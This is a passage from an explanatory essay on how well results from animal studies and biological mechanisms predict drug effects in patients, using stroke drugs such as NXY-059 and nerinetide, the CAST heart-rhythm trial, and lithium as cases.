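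These comparisons don't measure the bias exactly. Only three of the nine publications reported random assignment, so several of the comparisons may rest on the same few studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Whether the person measuring the damage knew which animals had received the drug made no significant difference. Even the randomised studies found a 20% reduction in damage, so poor methods alone do not explain the whole effect in animals.

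The review also lists other explanations that critics had proposed. One was that nobody had shown that NXY-059 trapped free radicals in the animals. If so, researchers had a plausible mechanism but had not confirmed its first step. Another was that a breakdown product of NXY-059 had caused the benefit in SAINT I, though that benefit may never have existed.

### Nerinetide and a mechanism proposed after a failure

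Nerinetide is a chain of 20 amino acids that interferes with PSD-95, a protein on the receiving side of the junction between two nerve cells. PSD-95 helps pass on the signals through which excess glutamate kills the receiving cell.

The drug had worked in a species close to ours. NEJM Clinician describes a randomised experiment in which a Canadian team gave 20 macaques the drug or a placebo one hour after a stroke. After 30 days, the treated animals had infarcts that were 70% smaller on average and did much better on cognitive tests. In a separate experiment, the drug still worked when treatment began after three hours.

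The large trial that followed, ESCAPE-NA1, enrolled 1,105 patients who were about to have a thrombectomy. Because the thrombectomy restored blood flow soon after treatment, the trial resembled the animal studies more closely than earlier trials had. The American Heart Association's *ESCAPE NA1 Trial* reports that 61.4% of patients on nerinetide and 59.2% on placebo could live independently after 90 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

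The result depended on whether patients had also received alteplase. *Lessons from Recent Advances in Ischemic Stroke Management* reports that among those who had not, 130 of 219 did well on nerinetide (59.3%), compared with 113 of 227 on placebo (49.8%). The nerinetide group also had smaller infarcts and fewer deaths. Among patients who had received alteplase, the nerinetide group did slightly worse than the placebo group. Subtracting the patients without alteplase from the totals shows that 207 of 330 did well on nerinetide (62.7%), compared with 216 of 329 on placebo (65.7%).

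The investigators' explanation for the difference was that alteplase works by producing plasmin, an enzyme that cuts up the protein holding a clot together, and that plasmin also cuts up nerinetide. Laboratory tests confirmed that it does, and patients who had received alteplase had lower peak levels of nerinetide in their blood. In 2020 The Hospitalist quoted the investigators as saying that this was evidence the difference was "not a chance finding", though they added that it needed confirmation.

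There were also reasons for doubt. The investigators had planned to compare patients with and without alteplase, but they had not expected a difference, and the animal studies had not shown one. This was one of 11 such comparisons, and by the calculation used earlier for 20 irrelevant features, 11 give a 43% chance of at least one false alarm. Bath, Howard and Hacke give its probability value as 0.033, but a standard correction for 11 comparisons would have required a value below 0.0045.

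If the explanation was right, nerinetide should help patients who don't receive alteplase. ESCAPE-NEXT tested this at 77 hospitals in 850 patients who had a thrombectomy and received no clot-dissolving drug. Hill, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy and safety of nerinetide in acute ischaemic stroke*, found that 45% of patients did well on nerinetide and 46% on placebo. The odds ratio was 0.97, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 1.30. The raw figures for the same kind of patient in ESCAPE-NA1 give an odds ratio of about 1.47, which is outside that interval.

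Plasmin probably does break down nerinetide, and ESCAPE-NEXT gives no reason to doubt it. But it was a mistake to infer that the drug works when plasmin doesn't break it down. Knowing how something could stop a drug from working doesn't show that the drug would otherwise work. The evidence that nerinetide would work without plasmin was still the single comparison in ESCAPE-NA1, and the laboratory tests made that evidence look stronger than it was.

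A later explanation is that nerinetide may work only if given early. In FRONTIER, a smaller trial, paramedics gave the drug before patients reached hospital. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era* reports no overall benefit, with 57% of patients doing well on nerinetide and 58% on placebo. But when researchers pooled the three trials and selected patients who were treated within three hours and were due to have their blood flow restored, 56% did well on nerinetide and 48% on placebo. The *ESO annual stroke evidence update 2025*, from the European Stroke Organisation, says this finding needs its own trial. The explanation is plausible, because brain cells die quickly and the macaques also received the drug early, but the alteplase explanation was also plausible.

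### How much to trust an explanation that comes after the result

Bath, Howard and Hacke describe five pairs of stroke trials, including the two of nerinetide. In each pair, the first trial found no overall benefit but one group of patients seemed to respond, and the second trial enrolled similar patients. None of the second trials is known to have succeeded. For the drug piracetam, the investigators found no benefit in their planned analysis of patients treated within six hours. They then moved the limit to seven hours, where the result looked better. The company stopped the second trial early and never published it.

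Glyceryl trinitrate, a drug that widens blood vessels by releasing nitric oxide, had much better support. Nitric oxide levels fall in stroke, early treatment had worked in animals, and a small ambulance trial had been positive. In a trial of 4,011 people, the 7% who entered within six hours of their stroke did much better with the drug than without it. Investigators then tested it in ambulances on 1,149 patients and found no benefit. Patients whose stroke came from bleeding did worse on the drug.

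Such explanations are weak evidence partly because people can usually find one for either result. Bath and his co-authors give the example of surgery on narrowed arteries in the neck, where men in a trial seemed to benefit more than women. One possible explanation is that women have smaller arteries, which could make surgery riskier. If women had benefited more, someone could have pointed out that men tend to have more advanced disease, which could make surgery riskier for men.

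An explanation offered after a failure can still have value. Endo's group also explained compactin's failure in rats only after seeing it, but the case for the drug soon rested on new successes in other species. Nerinetide also needed a new success, but it did not have one in ESCAPE-NEXT.

### What repeated success predicts

Statisticians have a standard way to turn a series of results into a prediction for the next setting. Suppose the true effect of a treatment differs from one setting to another. Call the true effect in setting number *i* θ_i (theta), and suppose these effects follow a bell curve around an average μ (mu) with variance τ² (tau squared):

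θ_i ~ N(μ, τ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across settings. Each study estimates the effect in its own setting, with some error because it uses a limited number of animals.

The average of the studies, *m*, is an estimate of μ, and it has a standard error, SE. The 95% prediction interval for the true effect in a new setting is

*m* ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE² covers uncertainty about the average, and τ² covers the difference between the new setting and the average one. The multiplier *t* comes from a standard table and is larger when there are few studies, because they give only a rough estimate of τ.

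Suppose eight studies find that a drug reduces brain damage by 30 percentage points on average, with τ equal to 15 points and a standard error of 5 points in each study. The standard error of the average is √((15² + 5²)/8), or about 5.6 points. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the average effect is 30 ± 1.96 × 5.6, or about 19 to 41 points, so the drug appears reliably beneficial.

For the prediction interval, the square root is √(15² + 5.6²), or about 16. With eight studies *t* is 2.45, so the interval is 30 ± 39, or about −9 to 69. In the next setting, the drug could do a little harm or remove most of the damage. With these numbers, all eight studies would come out positive about four times in five, so a drug that succeeded in all eight could still do harm in the ninth setting.

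With several hundred studies, the estimate of the average would be almost exact, but the prediction interval would still run from about 1 to 59 because the settings really do differ.

Real results can vary more than this. *Systematic review and stratified meta-analysis of the efficacy of RhoA* reports that a group of drugs reduced infarcts in animals by 37% on average across 41 comparisons, with a confidence interval of 29% to 46%. About 83% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies, and the rest was chance. If the comparisons are treated as equally precise, which is only roughly right, the standard deviation of the true effects (τ) is near 26 percentage points and the prediction interval is around −16% to 90%.

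Still, the invented example gives some support to enumerative induction. On those numbers, the drug has only between a 5% and 6% chance of failing to help in the new setting. The calculation used no knowledge of any mechanism, but it did rely on an assumption about how the new setting relates to the old ones.

### When the interval is too narrow

That assumption is called exchangeability. Settings are exchangeable if, before seeing the results, nobody has a reason to expect the new one to differ from the rest in any particular way. We can then treat the new setting as another draw from the distribution that produced the others. A ninth laboratory that uses the same kind of rat may meet this condition. A hospital does not if its patients are old, have high blood pressure and arrive after four hours, when the eight studies used young, healthy rats treated within an hour.

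The eight studies show how much results vary among laboratories with young rats, which is what τ measures, but they can't be used to estimate how much that difference matters. The step from rats to patients adds further uncertainty. If an investigator believed, on grounds other than the eight studies, that this step typically changes the effect by around 20 points in either direction, the interval in the example would widen to about −33 to 93.

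Investigators can predict whether a drug that works in animals will work in patients from knowledge of mechanisms, if they know what the drug does and how patients differ from rats at the relevant steps. They can also use the record of other drugs. By 2006, 97 stroke treatments had been tested in both the laboratory and patients, and about one had become an accepted treatment. Many of the trials were too small to show whether the treatment worked, so the true proportion of successes may be higher. Still, the record of earlier stroke drugs that had worked in animals would have led someone to expect NXY-059 to fail in patients, even though a count of the species in which it had worked suggested success. Both predictions use enumerative induction. The count of earlier drugs gave the better prediction because it included the step from animals to patients, and it required no knowledge of why those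 drugs had failed.

A flaw that all the studies share causes a different problem. Suppose poor methods add the same amount *b* to every result:

observed effect = true effect + *b* + chance error

Averaging many studies reduces the chance error but not *b*. The flaw doesn't increase τ either, because it shifts every result by the same amount, so the eight studies in the example would agree equally well with or without it. If *b* is 20 points, the true average benefit is only 10. The interval should then run from about −29 to 49, and the chance of no benefit in the new setting rises from under 6% to about 28%.

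This is why repeating a study in more laboratories, or even in more species, can give false confidence. If every laboratory uses the same flawed methods, each repetition will contain the same error. Reviewers could see the problem with NXY-059 because some studies had reported random assignment and others had not. If none had, comparing the published studies would not have revealed it.

Publication bias is a flaw of this kind, because it affects the whole published record. Researchers and journals are less likely to publish a study that finds no effect, so the published studies overstate the benefit. *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement* (Sena, van der Worp and colleagues, 2010) estimates that this bias exaggerates the benefits of stroke treatments in animals by about 30%. If that figure applied to NXY-059, its average of 43% would fall to about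 33%.

### Three explanations for the failures

The stroke drugs may have failed because the animal effects were inflated, because animals and humans differ, or because the trials treated different kinds of patients at different times. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the efficacy of tirilazad in experimental stroke*, about another drug aimed at free radicals, adds that any single trial may miss a real benefit. That is unlikely to explain the failure of NXY-059, at least in the kind of patient SAINT II enrolled, because the trial had more than 3,000 patients.

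Inflated effects in the animal studies are the explanation with the most direct evidence, which comes from comparing good studies with poor ones. They may not be the whole explanation, because the better studies of NXY-059 still found a reduction of about a fifth. There may therefore have been a real effect to transfer, in which case it matters whether humans share the mechanism. Nobody knows whether a reduction of that size would measurably lessen a patient's disability.

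Of the three explanations, only species differences are directly about mechanism. A trial of albumin, a blood protein that had looked protective in animals, may be a case of masking. According to *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, the investigators stopped the trial after 841 patients, when 44% of each group had reached the main outcome. Fluid in the lungs was much more common in patients who received albumin. That harm could have offset some benefit in the brain, but the drug may also have had no effect there.

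Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga think species differences are the one problem that better experiments can never solve. The ancestors of mice and humans separated about 85 million years ago, and small differences in receptors or enzymes can change how a drug acts. They point out that academic and industry researchers issued standards for animal stroke studies in 1999, but that by 2012 drugs that worked in animals were no more likely to work in patients than before.

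That evidence is weaker than it looks because researchers often ignored the standards. All nine publications on NXY-059 that measured infarcts appeared in 1999 or later, and only two reported random assignment, hidden assignment and blind measurement of the outcome. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga concede that poor methods may be part of the reason. Their argument also applies to every drug and every species, so it can't explain why statins transferred from dogs and monkeys to people while NXY-059 did not transfer from marmosets. Somebody would have to find the difference that mattered to explain that, and nobody has found it for most stroke drugs.

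There is also good evidence for the third explanation, that the trials differed from the animal studies in when treatment began and who received it. In the animal studies of NXY-059, the median delay before treatment was 145 minutes, while the average in SAINT II was 228 minutes. Rabbits improved if they got the drug early, but not if they got it after three hours or more. About 77% of the patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals, and in rats with high blood pressure the drug reduced infarcts by 18% instead of 48%. The timing mismatch was worse for tirilazad, which worked in animals when given within 10 minutes of the stroke, whereas investigators gave it to patients up to five hours afterward.

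Researchers can test whether timing and health change a drug's effect without understanding how the drug works, by treating some animals late or by using older and sicker ones. Knowing the mechanism can still help them foresee a failure. If a drug blocks a process that ends within three hours of a stroke, a trial that admits patients at six hours is unlikely to succeed.

The explanations can all be partly true. For NXY-059, the evidence supports both inflated results in the animal studies and a mismatch between those studies and the trials in timing and patients. A difference between species is also possible, but none has been identified. An investigator who insisted on evidence of mechanism before SAINT I would rightly have asked whether the drug trapped free radicals in a living brain, but could still have missed the lack of random assignment in the animal studies, which has nothing to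 do with how the drug works.

### The SPAN programme

After NXY-059 failed in patients, some researchers concluded that animal studies should look more like clinical trials. Bath, Macleod and Green proposed in *Emulating multicentre clinical stroke trials* that laboratories copy the design of those trials as far as possible. The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), an American programme, did this by having several laboratories test the same treatments under a common protocol. Animals were randomly assigned to treatments, and the people who judged the outcomes did not know which treatment each animal had received.

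SPAN compared six treatments in mice and rats over four stages, dropping weak candidates along the way. The researchers caused each stroke by pushing a thread into an artery and later pulling it out, much as a clot blocks an artery until a doctor removes it by thrombectomy. The main outcome was the corner test. A healthy rodent that walks into a corner turns left about as often as right, while one with damage on one side of the brain favours one direction.

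Bath, Howard and Hacke report that only uric acid lasted through all four stages and improved the main outcome. Uric acid occurs naturally in the blood and, like NXY-059, counters free radicals. Earlier animal studies had also found a benefit, but many were of low quality and showed signs of publication bias, so SPAN's result is much better evidence that the effect in rodents is real. SPAN may still overestimate the effect somewhat, because the best result among several candidates is usually partly due to luck.

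SPAN mainly addresses the first explanation for the failures, inflated effects. It can't do much about the second, because all its animals were rodents. The evidence for uric acid in patients is thin. A trial in people who had received alteplase found no overall benefit, but a later analysis found better results among 45 patients who had also had a thrombectomy. ESCAPE-NEXT also followed from a promising subgroup in a trial with no overall effect, but this time there is an independent experiment in animals whose treatment resembled thrombectomy. As of March 2025, researchers in the United States were planning a trial in thrombectomy patients, which would also be the first test of whether a success in SPAN carries over to people.

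## Heart-rhythm drugs: a plausible mechanism and more deaths

The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats, as doctors wanted, but patients who took them after a heart attack died more often than patients who took a placebo. The manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the drugs when this became public in April 1989 (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

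### The reasoning behind the drugs

A heart attack kills part of the heart muscle, usually because a clot has blocked an artery. Many survivors then have extra heartbeats, which start too early in the heart's lower chambers and often cause no symptoms. Some survivors later die suddenly, when the lower chambers fall into a fast or chaotic rhythm and stop pumping blood. Doctors put these facts together:

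1. Survivors with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.
2. Encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats.
3. The drugs should therefore prevent sudden deaths.

There was a plausible mechanism by which the drugs could prevent deaths. They block sodium channels, the pores that carry the current starting each heart muscle cell's electrical signal, so a stray signal is less likely to start or spread. An extra beat at the wrong moment might set off a chaotic rhythm, so fewer extra beats should mean fewer deaths. Earlier studies had also found that frequent extra beats predicted death, even after allowing for how well the heart pumped. The FDA had approved the drugs for dangerous rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors also used them widely to suppress extra beats that seemed harmless. According to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of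 Cardiac Arrhythmias*, they did so without verified evidence that the drugs reduced sudden death.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two facts, because a sign that predicts death need not cause it. Suppose 30% of survivors have badly scarred hearts, and 10% of that group die within a year, compared with 2% of the other survivors. Suppose also that 80% of those with bad scarring have extra beats, compared with 20% of the others, but that the beats are harmless. Then about 7% of people with extra beats will die within the year, compared with about 3% of people without them. A doctor who removed every extra beat would save nobody, because the scars would remain. In the notation of the transport formula, the earlier studies estimated P(death | extra beats), while the decision to prescribe depended on P(death | do(drug)).

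### The trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether the drugs saved lives. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's registry entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, had at least six extra beats an hour, and had mild symptoms or none.

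Before the comparison began, investigators gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine and checked whether the extra beats became less frequent. If they did, the investigators randomly assigned the patient to the active drug or a placebo, without telling the patient or doctors which. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) gives a total of 2,309 recruits by the end of March 1989, of whom 1,727 had responded and entered the comparison. Since the drugs had already suppressed these patients' extra beats, a failure to save lives would have to come from a later step in the argument.

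The design also could not count early deaths against a drug, because patients who died during the initial test of that drug never entered the comparison. CAST-II, a follow-up trial of moricizine, showed that this could matter. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators stopped the trial early, partly because too many patients died of heart problems in their first two weeks on the drug.

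In April 1989, the original trial's safety board found that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo, and the investigators stopped both drugs. In the final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch in 1991, 63 of 755 treated patients (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. This was about one extra death for every 21 people treated. From these counts, the drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.4, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5 to 3.7.

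Disturbances of heart rhythm killed 43 treated patients and 16 on placebo, which accounts for 27 of the 37 additional deaths. Other heart problems killed 17 treated patients and 5 on placebo, mostly through new heart attacks that left the heart unable to supply the body with blood. Yet fainting, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal rhythm disturbances were about equally common in both groups, so doctors who watched only for those would have had no warning. The investigators did not know how the drugs had caused the deaths.

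The argument therefore failed at the step from fewer extra beats to fewer deaths. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) concludes that suppressing these beats does not improve survival and that doctors should stop treating patients solely to suppress them. But the trial tested two drugs, and suppression was only one of their effects. The beats may have been a harmless sign of damage, or they may have been dangerous, and the drugs may have prevented some deaths while causing more in another way. CAST can't distinguish between these possibilities. Beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival in such patients, but according to Maloney, apparently not by suppressing extra beats. The beats were therefore a poor guide to benefit as well as to harm. Cholesterol could have been an equally poor guide for statins, so 4S had to count deaths.

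### The Russo-Williamson thesis

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires both a correlation and a mechanism. The correlation between treatment and outcome must remain after investigators allow for confounders, which are factors connected with both, like the scarring in the example above. The mechanism must lead from the treatment to the outcome and be able to account for the correlation. Williamson counts a claim as established only when investigators are confident enough to use it as evidence for further claims and confident that new findings won't overturn it.

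People ask for a mechanism because two things can be correlated without one causing the other. Williamson lists a dozen ways this can happen, including chance, confounding and measuring so many outcomes that one is bound to look good. He also discusses a tongue-in-cheek randomised trial in which prayers said in 2000 appeared to shorten the hospital stays of patients treated between 1990 and 1996. He holds that the trial does not establish an effect, because nothing in current science would let a prayer change the past. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, rejects the result without appealing to mechanisms. He points out that the prayers did not reduce deaths, that the researchers may have chosen the favourable outcomes afterwards, and that the differences were tiny.

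For extrapolation, Williamson also asks for both a correlation and a mechanism in the target setting. Investigators usually lack good trials there, so they show that the target's mechanisms resemble those in the study setting. The effect established in the study setting then supports the claim of a correlation in the target. The International Agency for Research on Cancer reasoned this way when it concluded that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical found in smoke, causes cancer in people. It had no human studies that measured both exposure and cancer, but it had excellent animal studies and excellent evidence that the human mechanisms were similar.

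Howick counts the heart-rhythm drugs among his objections to Russo and Williamson's thesis, but they never claim that a mechanism is enough. Before CAST, doctors had a plausible mechanism but no controlled study showing that treated patients lived longer, so by Russo and Williamson's standard nobody had established that the drugs saved lives. Williamson says that failures of this kind confirm the thesis, but that seems to overstate what CAST shows. It shows that medicine needs evidence about outcomes, which his opponents in evidence-based medicine already believe, since they usually rank randomised trials near the top and reasoning from mechanisms near the bottom. They dispute that medicine also needs evidence of mechanism, and CAST does not show that it does.

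The harm that CAST found is a better test of the disputed part. Doctors accepted that the drugs killed people because of one trial, while the investigators still did not know how. Williamson can reply that a large, well-run trial is itself evidence that some mechanism exists. Howick finds this circular, because if any trial that shows an effect also shows a mechanism, asking for a mechanism adds nothing to asking for the trial. For CAST he is right, since the thesis and its rival lead to the same conclusion. Their conclusions differ when other knowledge counts against any possible mechanism, as with prayers that affect the past.

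Hormone replacement therapy is a harder case for the thesis. One comparison of about 6,000 women found fewer deaths from causes other than cancer among those who took oestrogen, and other studies agreed. Researchers also had a proposed mechanism, in which oestrogen lowered blood fats, widened blood vessels and made clots less likely. A randomised trial then suggested that women on the treatment were more likely to die of heart disease, stroke, dementia and breast cancer. Howick points out that in the earlier data, women who did not take hormones were also more likely to be murdered. The treatment is unlikely to explain that, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. Williamson could fairly answer that weak studies had never established either the correlation or the mechanism, but this makes the quality of the evidence matter more than having evidence of both, which is close to Howick's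 view.

### Four problems with extrapolating from mechanisms

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, raise four problems and use CAST as an example. The example is awkward because no study in any population had shown that the drugs saved lives, so there was no such effect to extrapolate. Each problem can still be compared with what happened.

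The FDA had already recognised in its labelling that the drugs could worsen the heart's rhythm in some patients, so Howick and colleagues are only partly right that the drugs activated an unsuspected mechanism. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* (2024) adds that safety data from 1980 and 1985 had linked flecainide to such events, particularly in people with heart disease. Advertisements in medical journals had played down the risk, and doctors did not know how often it would kill patients who had few symptoms to begin with. They knew of one helpful process and one harmful process but could not work out the net effect without counting deaths.

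The same gap would have caused comparative process tracing to fail, because that method assumes that no path bypasses the stage being compared. An investigator who chose extra beats as that stage would have found them suppressed and missed the danger. Williamson replies to the problem of incomplete knowledge by arguing that investigators can show that two mechanisms are similar without knowing all their parts, for example by finding the same effect in varied species, but this still requires someone to have found the effect somewhere first.

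In laboratory tests, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that help break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. In a clinical study, however, it did not lower levels of male-type steroid hormones, presumably because the body compensated. CAST was different because the drugs did suppress extra beats in the patients under study. The two cases may still be loosely similar, since investigators checked for suppression under ordinary conditions, and Maloney suggests that the drugs could make a fatal rhythm more likely when part of the heart is short of blood. This would fit the finding that non-fatal heart attacks were equally common in both groups, while fatal ones were more common in patients taking the drugs.

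Williamson accepts that laboratory findings may not carry over, but replies that trials with strict entry rules have the same problem. Pérez-González and Iranzo make a similar point against him, arguing that if mechanisms are as sensitive to context as trial results are, evidence of mechanism can't remove the risk of applying a trial result in a new context.

Some drugs have paradoxical effects, causing the problem that doctors prescribe them to prevent. Epilepsy drugs can cause seizures, and antidepressants can make depression worse. In CAST, disturbed heart rhythm killed more patients on heart-rhythm drugs than on placebo. Howick and colleagues infer from such effects that even a mechanism shared by two populations may act differently in each. Williamson replies that trials are crucial for detecting these effects, but that only knowledge of the mechanism can explain them and so improve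 treatment.

Flecainide blocks sodium channels, which slows the heart's electrical signal and can stop an extra beat. In a scarred heart, though, a slowed signal can travel around the scar, excite muscle that has already recovered, and start a dangerous fast rhythm. This is a plausible explanation for the deaths, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) also attributes them to scarring and to muscle still short of blood. If so, scarring is a moderator that reverses the drug's effect. This supports Williamson's point about explaining reversals. It gives weaker support to the idea that knowing the mechanism would have prevented the mistake, because doctors knew that the drugs could disturb the rhythm and prescribed them anyway.

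Howick and colleagues argue that Steel's aflatoxin example does not escape the extrapolator's circle. They say that researchers needed studies of people to show that people break down the poison as rats do, and that those studies made the rat studies redundant. Williamson replies that evidence from the target population can be good enough to show that the mechanisms are similar but too weak to establish the effect by itself.

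CAST supports Williamson here. The drug had suppressed extra heartbeats in every patient in the comparison, but that did not show whether it would save or kill them. Human evidence about one stage of a mechanism does not establish the final outcome. Similarly, evidence that people process aflatoxin the same way rats do does not by itself show that it causes cancer in people, so the rat studies still contribute some evidence.

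### Supporting a transfer and withdrawing one

Howick and colleagues accept that knowing a mechanism sometimes helps, often by giving reason to expect a failure. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks down the drug, and frail old people have reduced liver function, so doctors should have suspected the danger.

Such cases fit Pérez-González and Iranzo's view that it is harder to support a transfer than to withdraw one. If two settings might differ at ten stages, a serious mismatch at one is enough to block the inference, while matches at nine still leave one stage unchecked. Even ten matches would not rule out an undiscovered mechanism in the target.

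A large part of the difficulty is masking, in which one mechanism offsets the effect of another. Suppose exercise makes soldiers lose weight while the army controls their meals, and a doctor then recommends it to people with painful knees, who eat what they like. Exercise burns calories in both groups, but it also increases appetite, so the second group may lose nothing or gain weight. Comparing how the two groups burn calories would not reveal this.

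Nikolai Anitschkow faced the same problem in 1933 with the finding that cholesterol in food damages rabbits' arteries. He had shown that a similar process occurs in people, but rats and some other species were resistant, which suggested that something in them counteracts it. People might have had the same protection, so Williamson thinks scientists were right not to treat this work as establishing that cholesterol in food damages people's arteries too.

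A nutrition programme in Bangladesh shows how one difference can undermine a programme in a new setting. It copied a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that had provided food, health care and advice to mothers and young children. In Tamil Nadu, severe malnutrition had fallen by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. The Bangladeshi programme had little or no measurable effect. In rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, mothers-in-law ran many households, and families often used the extra food in place of other food. A planner who knew this beforehand would have had good reason to doubt that the programme would work there. Howick and colleagues warn that the planner might still not have known how to fix the problem. Giving food directly to mothers, for instance, could have led resentful relatives to mistreat them.

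### Does masking affect a decision to withdraw?

Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that masking hardly threatens the negative use of mechanisms, which means withdrawing a transfer after finding a relevant difference. In their view, an unnoticed mechanism in the target would undermine the decision to withdraw only if it exactly compensated for the difference, and such a coincidence is very unlikely in complex systems.

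But compensation has to be exact only if the claim is that the effect will stay the same size. Suppose a drug raises recovery by 10 percentage points in the study population, but people in the target population lack the enzyme through which it is thought to work, so investigators might expect no benefit. If the drug also works through an unknown second route that adds 4 points, it still helps, although the compensation is far from exact. Overlooked routes also forced the cancer agency to reverse its downgrading of the plasticiser DEHP.

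Living things regulate many quantities, so a change in one process often triggers an opposing change in another, as it did in the rats given compactin. Close compensation therefore isn't always a coincidence, and the body's complexity is a poor reason to assume that it's rare.

These objections are weaker against Pérez-González and Iranzo's stated conclusion. They say that a relevant difference means the study no longer justifies inferring the effect in the target, not that the effect is absent there. An unnoticed mechanism can't make that conclusion wrong, even if it compensates exactly, because investigators can't base an inference on something they don't know about. Pérez-González and Iranzo need the argument about exact compensation only to predict that the effect will fail or change, and it is a weak argument for that prediction.

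The two conclusions lead to different estimates. Suppose one in ten drugs of a certain type helps patients, and a promising animal study raises the estimated chance that one of them will help to 50%. If investigators then find a difference between the animals and people that makes the study uninformative about people, the estimate should return to 10%. It should fall further only if the difference counts against the drug, for example because people lack the only molecule through which it could work. Investigators need to know more to lower the estimate below 10% than to disregard the animal study, because they must rule out other ways the drug could produce the same effect.

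### Flecainide after the trial

CAST's evidence of harm came from giving flecainide and encainide to people who had survived a heart attack. Guidelines later extended the warning against flecainide and related drugs to all other forms of structural heart disease, including thickened heart muscle. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that no relevant data supported this extension. It adds that few CAST patients had received treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Doctors had widened the arteries of 19%, and another 19% had had bypass surgery.

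If these differences matter, CAST doesn't justify concluding that flecainide would harm the other patients. That doesn't mean the drug is safe for them, and there is little direct evidence. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) describes the records of 229 children with heart defects or diseased heart muscle who took flecainide for rhythm problems that start above the lower chambers. Of these, 4.3% died and 3% had a cardiac arrest. After statistical adjustment, neither risk was higher than with other rhythm drugs. But doctors chose which children received flecainide and may have avoided it in those who seemed most vulnerable. The comparison also can't show whether flecainide is safer than no drug, which is what CAST tested in its patients.

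Guidelines may still be right to advise caution, because wrongly assuming safety could kill people and CAST showed that non-fatal problems may give no warning of fatal ones. However, *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2021) points out that this caution led doctors to use other rhythm drugs, which also have serious side effects. Finding out which risk is greater would take a trial in the patients concerned.

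## Drugs with unknown or mistaken mechanisms

The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide had a theory of how the drugs would save lives, but no trial that measured their effect on deaths. By contrast, randomised trials show that lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, works, but researchers still disagree about how after more than 70 years of use.

### How lithium came into use

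Bipolar disorder causes episodes of mania and usually also of depression. Mania is a state of extreme energy, little sleep and reckless judgement. In the 1940s the Australian psychiatrist John Cade suspected that it came from a poison in the body that patients passed in their urine. He injected urine into guinea pigs and found that some samples from manic patients were unusually deadly. To test whether uric acid contributed, he used its lithium salt because it dissolves well. The solution was less poisonous than he expected. He then injected lithium carbonate, which contains no uric acid, and the guinea pigs became placid for about two hours.

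Cade took lithium himself, came to no obvious harm, and gave it to patients. In 1949 he reported that all ten of his manic patients had improved, but the first of them died of lithium poisoning in 1950. His reasoning has not held up. Nobody has found the poison he thought caused mania, a placid guinea pig is a poor model of a recovering patient, and later writers have suspected that the animals were calm only because too much lithium had made them sick. The transfer from guinea pigs to people succeeded largely by luck.

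The case for lithium today rests on later comparisons with placebo. In 1954 Mogens Schou and colleagues in Denmark made this comparison in some of their 38 manic patients. In 1970 Poul Baastrup, Schou and others reported a trial in 84 women who had taken lithium for at least a year. Of these, 39 were switched to a placebo without knowing it, and 21 of them relapsed within five months. None of the 45 who stayed on lithium relapsed in that time.

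That result probably exaggerates the benefit. Women whom lithium had not helped or had made ill were unlikely to have stayed on it for a year, so the trial mostly left them out, much as CAST left out patients whose extra heartbeats had not responded. Stopping lithium suddenly can also bring on mania, so withdrawal may have caused some of the relapses. Later trials found smaller effects. In 1994 Charles Bowden and colleagues reported that 49% of 36 manic patients on lithium improved by at least half on a rating scale within three weeks, compared with 25% of 74 on placebo. In 2004 John Geddes and colleagues pooled five prevention trials with 770 participants and found that lithium reduced the risk of a new episode by about a third. The evidence was clearer for mania than for depression.

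Pooled trials suggested that lithium prevented suicide. But a trial published in 2022 tested it in 519 US veterans with depression or bipolar disorder and a recent suicidal crisis, and stopped early because lithium was making no difference. Many of the veterans had low levels of the drug in their blood, so the trial may have missed a real effect. Because there is no agreed mechanism, it is hard to say whether the result should lower confidence in lithium for other patients.

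### What is still in dispute

Lithium is a charged atom similar enough to magnesium to interfere with enzymes that need magnesium. Researchers have concentrated on two of these enzymes, inositol monophosphatase and GSK-3. Inositol monophosphatase recycles inositol, which cells use up when they pass on certain signals, so blocking the enzyme might calm overactive cells without affecting less active ones. GSK-3 controls many other proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them, and mice with less of it behave in some tests like mice on lithium.

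Lithium inhibits two enzymes at roughly the concentrations found in patients. Researchers disagree about which of them, if either, accounts for its effect on mood. A drug that blocked only one of them and prevented mania would be strong evidence for that enzyme's role, but no such drug has become an established treatment. Mouse tests can't answer the question because nobody knows how to identify mania in a mouse.

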